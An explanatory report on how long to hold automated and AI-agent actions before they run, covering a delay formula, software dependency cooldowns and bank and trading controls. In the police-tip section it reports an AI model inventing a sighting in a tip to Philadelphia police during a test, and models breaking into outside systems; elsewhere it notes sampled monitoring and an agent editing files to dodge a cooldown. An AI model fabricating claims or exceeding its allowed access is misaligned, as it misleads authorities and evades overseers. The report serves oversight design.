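A delay prevents harm only if someone notices the error and cancels the action before the delay ends. If nobody would notice a wrong payment for a month, holding it for a day prevents almost no harm. The best length for a cooling-off period therefore depends on how quickly people notice errors, as well as on the size of the loss and the drawbacks of waiting.

### A formula for the best delay

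Suppose that a held action runs unless someone cancels it. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action runs. People would never notice some errors, however long the hold lasted, so let f be the share they would eventually notice. They notice these at a constant rate of λ per hour, so it takes them 1/λ hours on average. Each hour of waiting causes a loss of c, whether or not the action is right.

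After d hours, a share e^(−λd) of the noticeable errors is still undiscovered. If the average time to notice an error is two hours, 61% are undiscovered after one hour, 37% after two and 14% after four. The expected cost of a delay of d hours is

cost = cd + fpL·e^(−λd)

Errors that nobody would ever notice add another (1 − f)pL. No delay changes that amount, so it doesn't affect the best length.

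At the start of the hold, waiting prevents losses at a rate of λfpL per hour. This rate falls as the hold goes on, because fewer errors are left to find. A delay therefore pays only if

λfpL > c

and it should end when the rate has fallen to c, which gives

d* = ln(λfpL/c)/λ

Suppose an action has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong and would lose $100,000 if it were. Running it immediately has an expected cost of $100. Suppose also that someone would notice every error (f = 1), after two hours on average (λ = 0.5), and that waiting costs $1 an hour. Then λfpL is $50 an hour, and the best delay is 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8 hours. The wait costs $7.80 and the errors still undiscovered at the end cost $2 on average, so the total expected cost falls from $100 to about $10.

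If waiting costs $60 an hour, no delay is worthwhile, because even the first minutes of delay prevent losses at a rate of only $50 an hour.

Out of 1,000 actions, 999 correct ones wait 7.8 hours so that someone can catch the one wrong action. The waiting costs about $7,800 in total and prevents an average of $98,000 in losses.

### How detection time changes the answer

The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only the average time to notice an error.

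| Average time to notice an error | Best delay | Errors caught during the delay | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.6 hours | 99.5% | $3 |
| 2 hours | 7.8 hours | 98% | $10 |
| 10 hours | 23 hours | 90% | $33 |
| 24 hours | 34 hours | 76% | $58 |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 28% | $96 |
| 100 hours or more | No delay | None | $100 |

As detection gets slower, the best delay first gets longer, because catching the same share of errors takes more time. It is longest when detection takes about 37 hours, then shrinks because each hour of waiting catches so few errors that it is hardly worth the $1 it costs. It reaches zero when detection takes 100 hours. In general, this break-even detection time is fpL/c, the expected loss from noticeable errors divided by the hourly cost of waiting.

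The share of errors that anyone would notice, f, affects the expected cost much more than it affects the best length of delay. If f is 0.5 instead of 1, the best delay falls only from 7.8 to 6.4 hours, but the expected cost rises from $10 to $58, because half of the errors get through however long the delay is. A soft delete raises both f and λ compared with a silent queue, because the people affected notice the deletion.

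A company can estimate f and λ by planting harmless mistakes among its held actions. If people report 12 of 20 planted mistakes, f is roughly 0.6, and the average time to those 12 reports is roughly 1/λ. Researchers have measured detection times on a much larger scale for malicious software packages.

When the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to assume that detection is slow. Suppose a company assumes that detection takes two hours on average and chooses the 7.8-hour delay, but the true average is eight hours. Its expected cost is then $45 per action, which is $17 more than with the best delay of about 20 hours. If the company instead waits 20 hours when the true average is two, its expected cost is $20 per action, which is $10 more than with the 7.8-hour delay.

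### A false police tip found after 72 days

Some errors go unnoticed for far longer than any delay in the table. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It made up a claim that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

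The model was in an automated test that had it invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But neither Anthropic nor the police noticed the tip for 72 days, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

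With an average detection time of 72 days, or 1,728 hours, λfpL in the example is about 6 cents an hour. Waiting costs $1 an hour, so no delay is worthwhile. A seven-day hold would cost $168 per action and save only $9, because it would catch about 9% of errors.

One case doesn't establish an average. The 72 days are also the time it took to find an action that had already run. Someone reading a list of held forms might have spotted a message about a murder immediately, in which case a short hold would have been enough. This works only if someone is assigned to read the list. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked the company who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs.

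Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly explains why detection was so slow. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of the transcripts. Sampling limits f, because if a monitor reads 5% of transcripts and nobody else is looking, f can't exceed 0.05 however long the hold lasts. With that limit, the best delay in the example is under two hours and saves about $1 of the $100, even if the monitor takes only two hours on average.

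Searching afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first pass checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

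In August, Anthropic announced a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it catches the errors it recognises almost immediately, they require no delay beyond the check itself. It might not have stopped the police tip, since that test was meant to use real web pages.

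The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the automated test after finding the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off internet access in all internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The formula supports improving monitoring first, because when detection takes months, a delay of reasonable length does no good. In the example, reducing the average detection time from 72 days to two hours makes a 7.8-hour delay worthwhile, and the two changes together save $90 per action.

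The exception is a delay that costs almost nothing, such as a soft delete of old data. If keeping the data costs one cent an hour, a delay is worth its cost even when detection takes 72 days on average. But the best delay is then 126 days, and it lowers the expected cost only to $48. If detection took two hours on average, the best delay would be 17 hours and the expected cost would be about 19 cents.

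### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that an error is as likely to come to light in one hour as in the next. That is false if a manager reviews held actions only on Mondays at 9 am, since a hold from Tuesday to Sunday would catch nothing. Suppose the manager catches every error and requests arrive at random times during the week. With the numbers above, each hour of a fixed hold costs $1 and prevents only about 60 cents of losses, so any fixed hold of up to a week costs more than it saves. But holding every action until the next Monday review costs an average of $84 and prevents an average of $100 in losses. A hold should therefore end after a review instead of after a set number of hours.

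The company could reduce the average cost to about $70 by holding only requests made in the 100 hours before the review and letting the rest run immediately. This would be a bad defense against an attacker, because any request submitted on a Tuesday would run without delay.

The formula also assumes that every hour of waiting costs the same. Often an action can wait at little cost until a deadline, and then the cost jumps. Suppose the two-hour example has a deadline after five hours, and missing it costs $50. The expected cost is about $13 if the wait ends at five hours and about $60 if it runs the full 7.8 hours. If missing the deadline cost only $2, the longer wait would be slightly better. An agent can often avoid this choice by making the request earlier. If it prepares a payment five days before the due date, the hold may cost nothing.

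Attackers can choose a time when nobody is watching. Suppose staff take two hours on average to notice an error during working hours, 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, and never notice one outside them. A 7.8-hour hold that starts at 6:30 pm on a Friday ends at about 2:20 am on Saturday, before anyone could have noticed the error. The obvious fix is to count only working hours, so that the hold ends just before 5 pm on Monday. The action then waits about 70 hours, and the expected cost is $72, still less than $100. If waiting cost $2 an hour, the hold would no longer be worth its cost for an ordinary request, but it could still be for one made on a Friday night if attackers prefer that time. The false police tip was also submitted late on a Saturday, but it came from an automated test, so it is not evidence of when attackers act.

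Each action added to a queue makes the others less likely to get attention. The number of actions waiting is the number that arrive per hour multiplied by the length of the hold in hours. If agents request 500 actions a day, a 7.8-hour hold keeps about 160 waiting, and a seven-day hold keeps 3,500. If a reviewer can read only 100 of the 500 each day and chooses them at random, f is at most 0.2. The best delay then falls to 4.6 hours, and the expected cost is about $87 per action, not much less than with no hold.

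Holding fewer actions works better. Suppose a program can pick out the riskiest 100 of each day's 500 actions, and these contain 80% of the errors. If the company holds only those 100, for 10.6 hours each, and the reviewer reads them all, the average cost across all 500 falls to about $23 per action. Exempting urgent actions also shortens the queue, but then it matters who decides which actions are urgent.

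Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every one that the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic doesn't say whether the workload caused those dismissals. Whatever the cause, a hold is no more useful when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning than when nobody reads it.

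### The value of keeping an option open

Economists made the case for waiting before an irreversible choice long before anyone applied it to software. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. If development is irreversible and people may learn more about those benefits later, preserving the area for now has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, used the term option value for a similar idea.

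Suppose a dam worth $100 million would destroy a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth $40 million or $140 million, and a survey will show which within a year. Building now gains $10 million on average. If the builder waits for the survey, there is a 50% chance of gaining $60 million and a 50% chance that the dam isn't worth building, so the average gain is $30 million. The survey therefore adds $20 million, so waiting is better if a year's delay costs $5 million. Without the survey, waiting would only lose the $5 million.

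Holding an agent's action likewise has value only if information arrives during the wait. The economic argument also adds three things to the formula. First, L should include only the part of the loss that nobody can recover. If a company can restore a deleted file for $20, then L is $20 plus any harm done in the meantime, however valuable the file is.

Second, waiting can be worthwhile even when the request contains no mistake. Deleting a finished project's files may be the right decision given what a company knows today, but a client may ask for them three weeks later. The chance of such a change belongs in p, which should cover every reason the company might want to cancel before the hold ends. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* makes the same argument about investment by firms, which can't recover most of what they spend but can often wait until they know more about prices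 and costs.

Third, the delay has to preserve the available options. A held payment can still be made or called off, but delaying the cancellation of a stolen password gives the thief time to do irreversible damage.

The simple argument for delay applies to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a database. It is less reliable for deciding how much to do now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail, for instance when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

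When an agent deletes accounts in bulk, the useful information may come only from complaints about the first accounts deleted, whereas the survey results in the dam example arrive whether or not anyone builds. Deleting a small batch first and then waiting can therefore be more useful than delaying the whole job.

### Leaving time to respond

In *Time Based Security* (1999), the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a simpler test for any defence. Let P be the time for which the protection holds out against an attacker, D the time it takes to detect the attack and R the time it takes to respond. The defence works if

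P > D + R

A safe that takes a burglar 30 minutes to open (the protection time, P) is good enough if the alarm goes off within five minutes (the detection time, D) and guards arrive ten minutes later (the response time, R), but it is useless if nobody checks the alarm until morning. With no protection, the attacker can act freely for D + R. For an agent's action, P is the length of the hold.

Schwartau's test adds the response time, which the formula left out by assuming that whoever notices an error can cancel the action immediately. Yue, for example, had to reach another computer first. If responding always takes R hours, only errors that come to light in the first d − R hours of the hold do any good, and the best delay becomes

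d* = R + ln(λfpL/c)/λ

If a response takes one hour, the best delay in the example rises from 7.8 to 8.8 hours, and the expected cost rises by $1. The condition λfpL > c no longer guarantees that a delay is worth its cost, because the first R hours of the delay, where R is the response time, cost money and prevent nothing. If a response took more than about 90 hours, no delay in the example would be worth its cost, even with two-hour detection.

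Separating D from R also shows which one to improve. In a case that came to light in April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to access Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Halving the response time would have saved 45 minutes, while halving the detection time would have saved a week or more. In the case of the police tip, Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it. If the tip had reached investigators, they could have followed a false lead for 81 days.

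A company that uses averages in Schwartau's inequality can end up with a hold that is too short. If detection takes two hours on average and the response takes one, a hold of just over three hours would seem long enough. But if detection times vary as the formula assumes, about 37% of errors would still get through, compared with 2% for the 8.8-hour hold. If an attacker can choose when to act, D should be the detection time at the worst moment, such as the start of a holiday weekend. The inequality also leaves out the harm done by waiting, so a company can use it to check whether a hold is long enough, but not whether the hold is worth having.

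## How long a wait catches most malicious software updates?

In the best-documented attacks, waiting one day before installing a new version would have blocked most malicious updates, and waiting three days would have blocked nearly all. Researchers can measure detection times well because public registries record when each version appeared, and incident reports often include the time it was removed.

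Most software relies on packages, which are code that other people publish in registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version of a popular package. Automated tools and coding agents may install it within minutes, and the registry removes it once someone notices. A dependency cooldown is a rule that refuses any version younger than a set age. It is a cooling-off period that users impose on themselves, and the registry in effect cancels the update by removing the bad version.

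The attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models, shows how quickly a malicious update can be installed. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers used a leaked token to publish versions that stole credentials from anyone who installed them. One version appeared at 10:52 UTC on 24 March 2026. According to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a plug-in for the coding tool Cursor reconnected six minutes later and automatically downloaded it. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:38 according to Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon*, or at 11:25 according to BestHub. In either case, a half-day cooldown would have prevented the download.

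### Evidence from past attacks

William Woodruff's November 2025 post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, bases its argument on ten attacks. In eight of them, attackers had less than a week to reach victims. According to a passage quoted in insanitybit's *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), Woodruff concluded that a seven-day cooldown would have prevented the vast majority of the attacks and that a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one. The exception must be the backdoor in the compression tool xz, which went undetected for five weeks. Woodruff called the sample very small.

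GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. In one, in September 2025, an attacker phished an npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. These versions replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in people's browsers and were online for about two hours. GitHub chose a three-day wait because most such attacks end sooner, but it doesn't say how many of the 21 incidents that wait would have stopped.

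The most detailed measurement is in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious versions of existing packages. The versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. The paper also measures how long advisories took to appear for 4,229 malicious npm versions, using malware advisories published between April 2023 and September 2026.

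| Length of the wait | Malicious versions kept out, of 41 | Incidents stopped completely, of 12 | Versions in the larger set with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 10 | 76% |
| 3 days | 40 | 11 | Between 76% and 83% |
| 7 days | 40 | 11 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 11 | 90% |

The three-day row follows from the other figures, since every version with a known removal time was removed within 2.5 days. The remaining version has no known removal time, so it counts as a failure for every length of wait.

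Detection looks slower in the larger set, partly because advisories often appear after the registry has removed a version. That set probably also includes more obscure packages, which fewer people examine. Both sets leave out undiscovered attacks, so a wait would stop a smaller share of attacks than either column suggests.

Some malicious versions also stay online longer than the formula for the best delay assumes. If people found them at a constant rate, a median of 3.1 hours would leave about 0.5% online after a day. Of the 40 versions with known removal times, 4 (10%) were still online after a day, all or most of them from a single incident. A company that bases its wait on typical cases may therefore make it too short.

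### A wait compared with a check

A cooldown can stop an attack that no automated check recognises. Santos-Grueiro compared cooldowns with an optional check in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, which refuses a version if its publication records are weaker than those of an earlier version. For example, a maintainer's automated system may normally attach a signed record of how it built the package, but an attacker with a stolen password may publish without one.

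The check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions, while a one-day wait kept out 36. In 15 of the 17 cases, the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and pass the check. The check also blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages, mostly because of one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

The check flagged all five versions that a one-day wait missed, so the two together would have stopped all 41. This result depends on the attackers not adapting, but it is a good reason to use a check alongside a wait. To succeed, an attack would then have to pass the check and also last longer than the wait.

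### How the feature spread

Renovate, a tool that proposes software updates, introduced a waiting period in 2019 to keep projects stable, because npm lets publishers withdraw a version within 72 hours of publishing it, and a withdrawal could break projects that had already adopted that version. Protection from attacks became the main reason for waiting in 2025, when many tools added similar settings.

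| Date | Tool | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | Optional cooldown |
| September 2025 | pnpm and Yarn, for JavaScript | Optional minimum age |
| October 2025 | Bun, for JavaScript | Optional minimum age |
| December 2025 | Deno, for JavaScript, and uv, for Python | Optional minimum age |
| January 2026 | pip, for Python | Fixed cut-off date, with a minimum age added in April |
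| February 2026 | npm, for JavaScript | Optional minimum age |
| June 2026 | Bundler, for Ruby | Optional cooldown |
| July 2026 | Dependabot | Three-day cooldown by default |

Most of these dates come from Willison and from Nesbitt's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, which tracks the feature across tools. GitHub announced the first Dependabot change in *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) and the default cooldown in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Rust's package manager, Cargo, had an experimental version by August 2026, and *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that a regular opt-in setting would follow.

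The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of extensions by two hours, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. A two-hour wait would have let through more than half of the malicious versions in Santos-Grueiro's sample, although people may find malicious extensions faster or slower than they found those versions.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, before Dependabot applied a cooldown by default, 135 of them added one. The researchers could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. None of the 135 had abandoned the feature entirely by the end of the study.

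Seven days was the most common setting, used in 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay, but Tanaka and colleagues point out that this doesn't show seven days is best. In 43 cases, a project added the cooldown after a warning from a linter, a program that checks code or settings for problems. According to Nesbitt, one such linter, zizmor, warns by default about any cooldown shorter than seven days. Seven days may therefore be popular partly because it meets the linter's threshold.

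### Settings that do nothing

A cooldown can also fail because the software ignores it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a case from May 2026, when a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its publication. The project had a seven-day cooldown, but its version of the package manager pnpm was too old to support the setting and skipped it without an error. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to the release of a malicious Nx extension a week later.

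Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose settings used "default" instead of "default-days", so its four-day cooldown had no effect. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that the latest major versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

Even a working cooldown may not be strict. Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day wait by default, but it installs a version less than a day old if no older one meets the request. A project that specifies exactly the poisoned version would therefore still get it. In recent versions of pnpm, the wait is strict if users set it themselves. The simplest way to test a cooldown is to request a harmless package published that day and see whether the software refuses it.

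### If everyone waits

The main objection to cooldowns is that they depend on other people not using them. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those who install immediately act as unpaid testers. They get hacked, the registry removes the package, and everyone who waited benefits. If everyone waited a week, the attack might begin a week later.

The usual reply is that scanners find most attacks, and the waiting period doesn't delay scanning. Security companies examine new packages as soon as they appear, because finding an attack is good advertising. In a forum thread about Paterson's essay, *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a commenter who appears to be Woodruff wrote that scanning had found the LiteLLM attack and a related one on the security tool Trivy. Both attacks had victims, but the commenter thought timely discovery didn't depend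 on them.

LiteLLM is a poor example, however, because a victim seems to have found the malware before scanners did. Integrity360 reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack after the malware crashed their system. A bug that better-written malware would not have had made it start copies of itself, about 11,000 by BestHub's account, until the computer ran out of memory. Scanners might have found the malware soon afterwards anyway.

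The objection weakens the case for a universal cooldown but doesn't defeat it. Suppose scanners would find 80 of 100 attacks within a week, and the other 20 are discovered only after someone installs the package. If everyone waits a week, the 80 do no harm, and the other 20 do about as much harm as they would have without a cooldown, but a week later. Neither GitHub nor Santos-Grueiro reports how many attacks scanners found without a victim, so the real split is unknown.

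Insanitybit objects that the evidence comes from a time when most targets updated quickly, so nobody knows how attackers would adapt if most targets waited. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages. Staying hidden for a week is still harder than staying hidden for an hour, but some attackers will manage it.

Two proposals would reduce the dependence on early victims. Paterson wants registries to hold new uploads in a queue, where scanners could examine every release before anyone could install it. This single change at the registry would replace separate settings in every project, but it doesn't help with the 20 attacks that only users would reveal. For those, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, by quad, proposes releasing new versions to users in stages. If 1% of users got a version on the first day, such an attack would reach far fewer of them,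 and choosing the 1% at random each time would spread the risk among users.

The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar. A new version normally goes first to a branch called unstable, then moves to testing after 2 to 10 days. Its stable branch has a separate release process. People who choose unstable know they are getting newer, less tested software.

### Attacks that outlast or avoid the wait

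An attacker can leave malicious code dormant until the cooldown has passed. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's maintainer or a compromised build system. A scanner may still detect dormant code by reading it, since the code is public throughout the wait. But the xz backdoor was discovered only because a system ran more slowly than expected. If fewer people had installed it early, it might have taken even longer to find.

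An attacker can also make new code look old. PyPI used to let maintainers add files to releases of any age, so someone with a stolen token could have added a poisoned file to a release old enough to pass a cooldown. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. Nesbitt describes a related weakness in how Dependabot handles GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps in automated jobs. Dependabot counts age from the date of the code change, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

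Insanitybit would rather limit what packages can do, for example by preventing installation scripts from reading credentials or connecting to the internet. That would help against attacks that go undetected for longer than a cooldown, and npm has since started blocking installation scripts by default. But a compromised package can also act later, when the finished program runs, as the code in chalk did. A project can use these limits together with a cooldown.

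### Delayed fixes

Waiting also delays security fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws. GitHub therefore applies its three-day default only to ordinary version updates and proposes security updates immediately. Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can also lift the wait when someone publishes an advisory about the version a project is using. As insanitybit points out, an attacker could try to abuse this exception by reporting a flaw in the old version so that people rush to install the malicious new one.

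The exception covers only fixes the tool recognises as security updates. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 flaws in Java packages. In about 82% of those with complete dates, the repaired version came out before the US national vulnerability database listed the flaw. About 43% of the fixes had no public sign that they concerned security. A cooldown would treat many of these as ordinary updates and delay them.

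A three-day delay is short compared with the time projects already take to adopt a repaired version. The median was 10.4 days for projects that used Dependabot for version updates and 110.6 days for those without Dependabot. The gap may partly reflect better-maintained projects choosing Dependabot. Even with three more days, a typical project using Dependabot would still update far sooner than a typical project without it. It is therefore reasonable to add a cooldown to automatic updates, but not to use it as a reason to stop updating.

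The inconvenience of waiting is harder to measure. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that routes downloads through a proxy, a program between its computers and the public registries. In twelve days the proxy refused 71 downloads for being too new, about six a day. Those that Jurković checked were normal releases of common tools. Most projects can use last week's version of such a tool, so a refusal often causes little trouble, but a developer who needs a new feature or bug fix has to wait or ask for an exception.

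### Waits for agents' own actions

Cooldowns apply directly to coding agents that install packages. An agent gains little from a version released an hour ago, and it may install dozens of packages without a person looking at any of them. A proxy is a better place to enforce the cooldown than the project's files, which an agent could edit to get past an error.

The three-day figure doesn't carry over to other actions, such as deleting records or sending payments. Thousands of strangers can look at a public package during its cooldown, including companies that profit from finding malware, but often nobody looks at an action in a private agent's queue. The false police tip from Anthropic's test went unnoticed for 72 days, far longer than any malicious version with a known removal time in Santos-Grueiro's sample.

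While a cautious user waits, other people can also run the package. If it is malicious, their computers may crash or their credentials may leak, which provides evidence that a list of new releases can't. A soft delete also produces evidence of harm while the data can still be restored, but a queued deletion produces none until it runs.

Once someone discovers a malicious package, everyone who has not yet installed it can be protected, because they would all have received the same code. Most agent actions differ, so catching one wrong payment may not help anyone catch the next. The exception is when a company gives many agents the same job. If forty agents are about to apply the same change to forty databases, the company can let one go first on the least important database, check the result after a day, and then release the other thirty-nine.

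A company has to measure how quickly errors are found in its own queue. If half of the harmless errors it plants there as a test are still undiscovered after three days, a three-day hold is too short to catch most mistakes, even if the same wait works well for software packages.

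## How do banks and markets use caps and holds?

Trading firms and banks had to limit automated errors and fraud long before AI agents could place orders or make payments. A share order can execute in a fraction of a second, so trading firms rely mostly on caps. Many bank payments can wait a day or more without much harm, so banks can also use holds.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the incident to old code that no longer counted what it had traded.

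Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out for execution. An old function called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new software, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

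On 1 August, that server ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders. Without a working count, it kept trading after they were complete. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks.

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have let most of them through. A cap on the total would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these trades accumulated, but nothing stopped the orders when the account went over it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

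The limit did not need to be precise. If positions had grown at the same rate, an automatic stop at $200 million would have ended the trading in under a minute and a half, with positions at about 3% of their final size. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $14 million.

Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too. An automatic stop would have helped because it doesn't require anyone to find the cause first.

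Knight also missed an earlier warning. Starting at 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had also installed the new software in stages over several days, but this revealed nothing, presumably because the stock exchange programme that used it only started on 1 August. Waiting after disabling an encryption key is similarly uninformative if no program tries to use the key in that time.

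A US rule in force since 2011 already required brokers to have automatic limits on their total exposure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under that rule.

### The EU limit on repeated trades

EU law requires several automatic limits of the kind Knight lacked. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm, before it deploys a trading algorithm, to limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, although this would not reverse completed trades.

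Article 15 lists the checks that apply to orders before they reach the market. The table shows what effect these checks would probably have had if Knight had used them.

| Control | What it does | Probable effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Would have blocked some orders once prices had moved far enough |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders | Little, because the orders were small |
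| Maximum number of messages | Limits how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends | Could have stopped the trading, depending on how far the limit was above normal traffic |
| Repeated execution throttle | Switches trading off after a strategy has run a set number of times | Would have stopped the trading within seconds if it counted the small orders |

The throttle is the closest of these to a batch limit. Once a strategy has run the set number of times, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Each restart therefore authorises a limited number of further executions. But the article leaves the number to the firm and doesn't specify what the staff member has to check. Someone who restarts the system several times a day may do it out of habit, like a user who clicks through permission prompts.

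The throttle's effect also depends on what the firm counts. Knight's server made about 1,500 trades a second on average, so a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds. A limit of 1,000 customer orders would not have stopped it, because 212 customer orders caused all the damage.

In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, expects firms to apply their limits to the original order and to each smaller order, and to check that the smaller orders together don't exceed the original. ESMA says the last check is meant to catch loops. At Knight, this check would have stopped each of the 212 orders as soon as the order was complete.

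The briefing is not binding. It followed a 2024 review of firms' controls, which was prompted by a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The review assessed whether the controls were adequate and did not measure how many losses they had prevented. ESMA lets a firm leave out the throttle if its strategies don't run repeatedly in a preset way or if another control does the same job, as long as the firm justifies this in its annual self-assessment.

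ESMA distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. Traders can't override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, and they may not split an order into smaller ones to get around the block. A soft block has a lower threshold and works as a warning. The trader can override it, but ESMA recommends making the override take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. If soft blocks keep triggering, the staff who monitor trading should get an alert.

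A company could set both kinds of limit for an agent, such as a warning at 50 deletions and a hard stop at 200. Having to retype the details would not slow an agent down, so the warning has to go to a person.

If a firm still wants to submit a blocked order, the regulation allows a temporary exception for that specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is like approving one large deletion without raising the limit for later ones.

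Human approval doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic even when a trader authorises the orders, if an algorithm sets details such as the price or quantity.

### The UK's four-day hold on suspicious payments

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. The customer has already approved the payment, so asking them to approve it again may achieve little. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) therefore gave UK banks and other payment firms more time to investigate from 30 October 2024.

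A bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day after it receives the order. It can now wait until the end of the fourth business day, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. By the end of the next business day, it has to establish those grounds and tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it.

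For a payment ordered on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Friday to decide whether to make the payment. For a payment ordered on a Friday, the deadlines are Monday and Thursday, assuming no public holidays. Because the law counts business days, an attacker can't use up the hold by ordering a payment just before a weekend.

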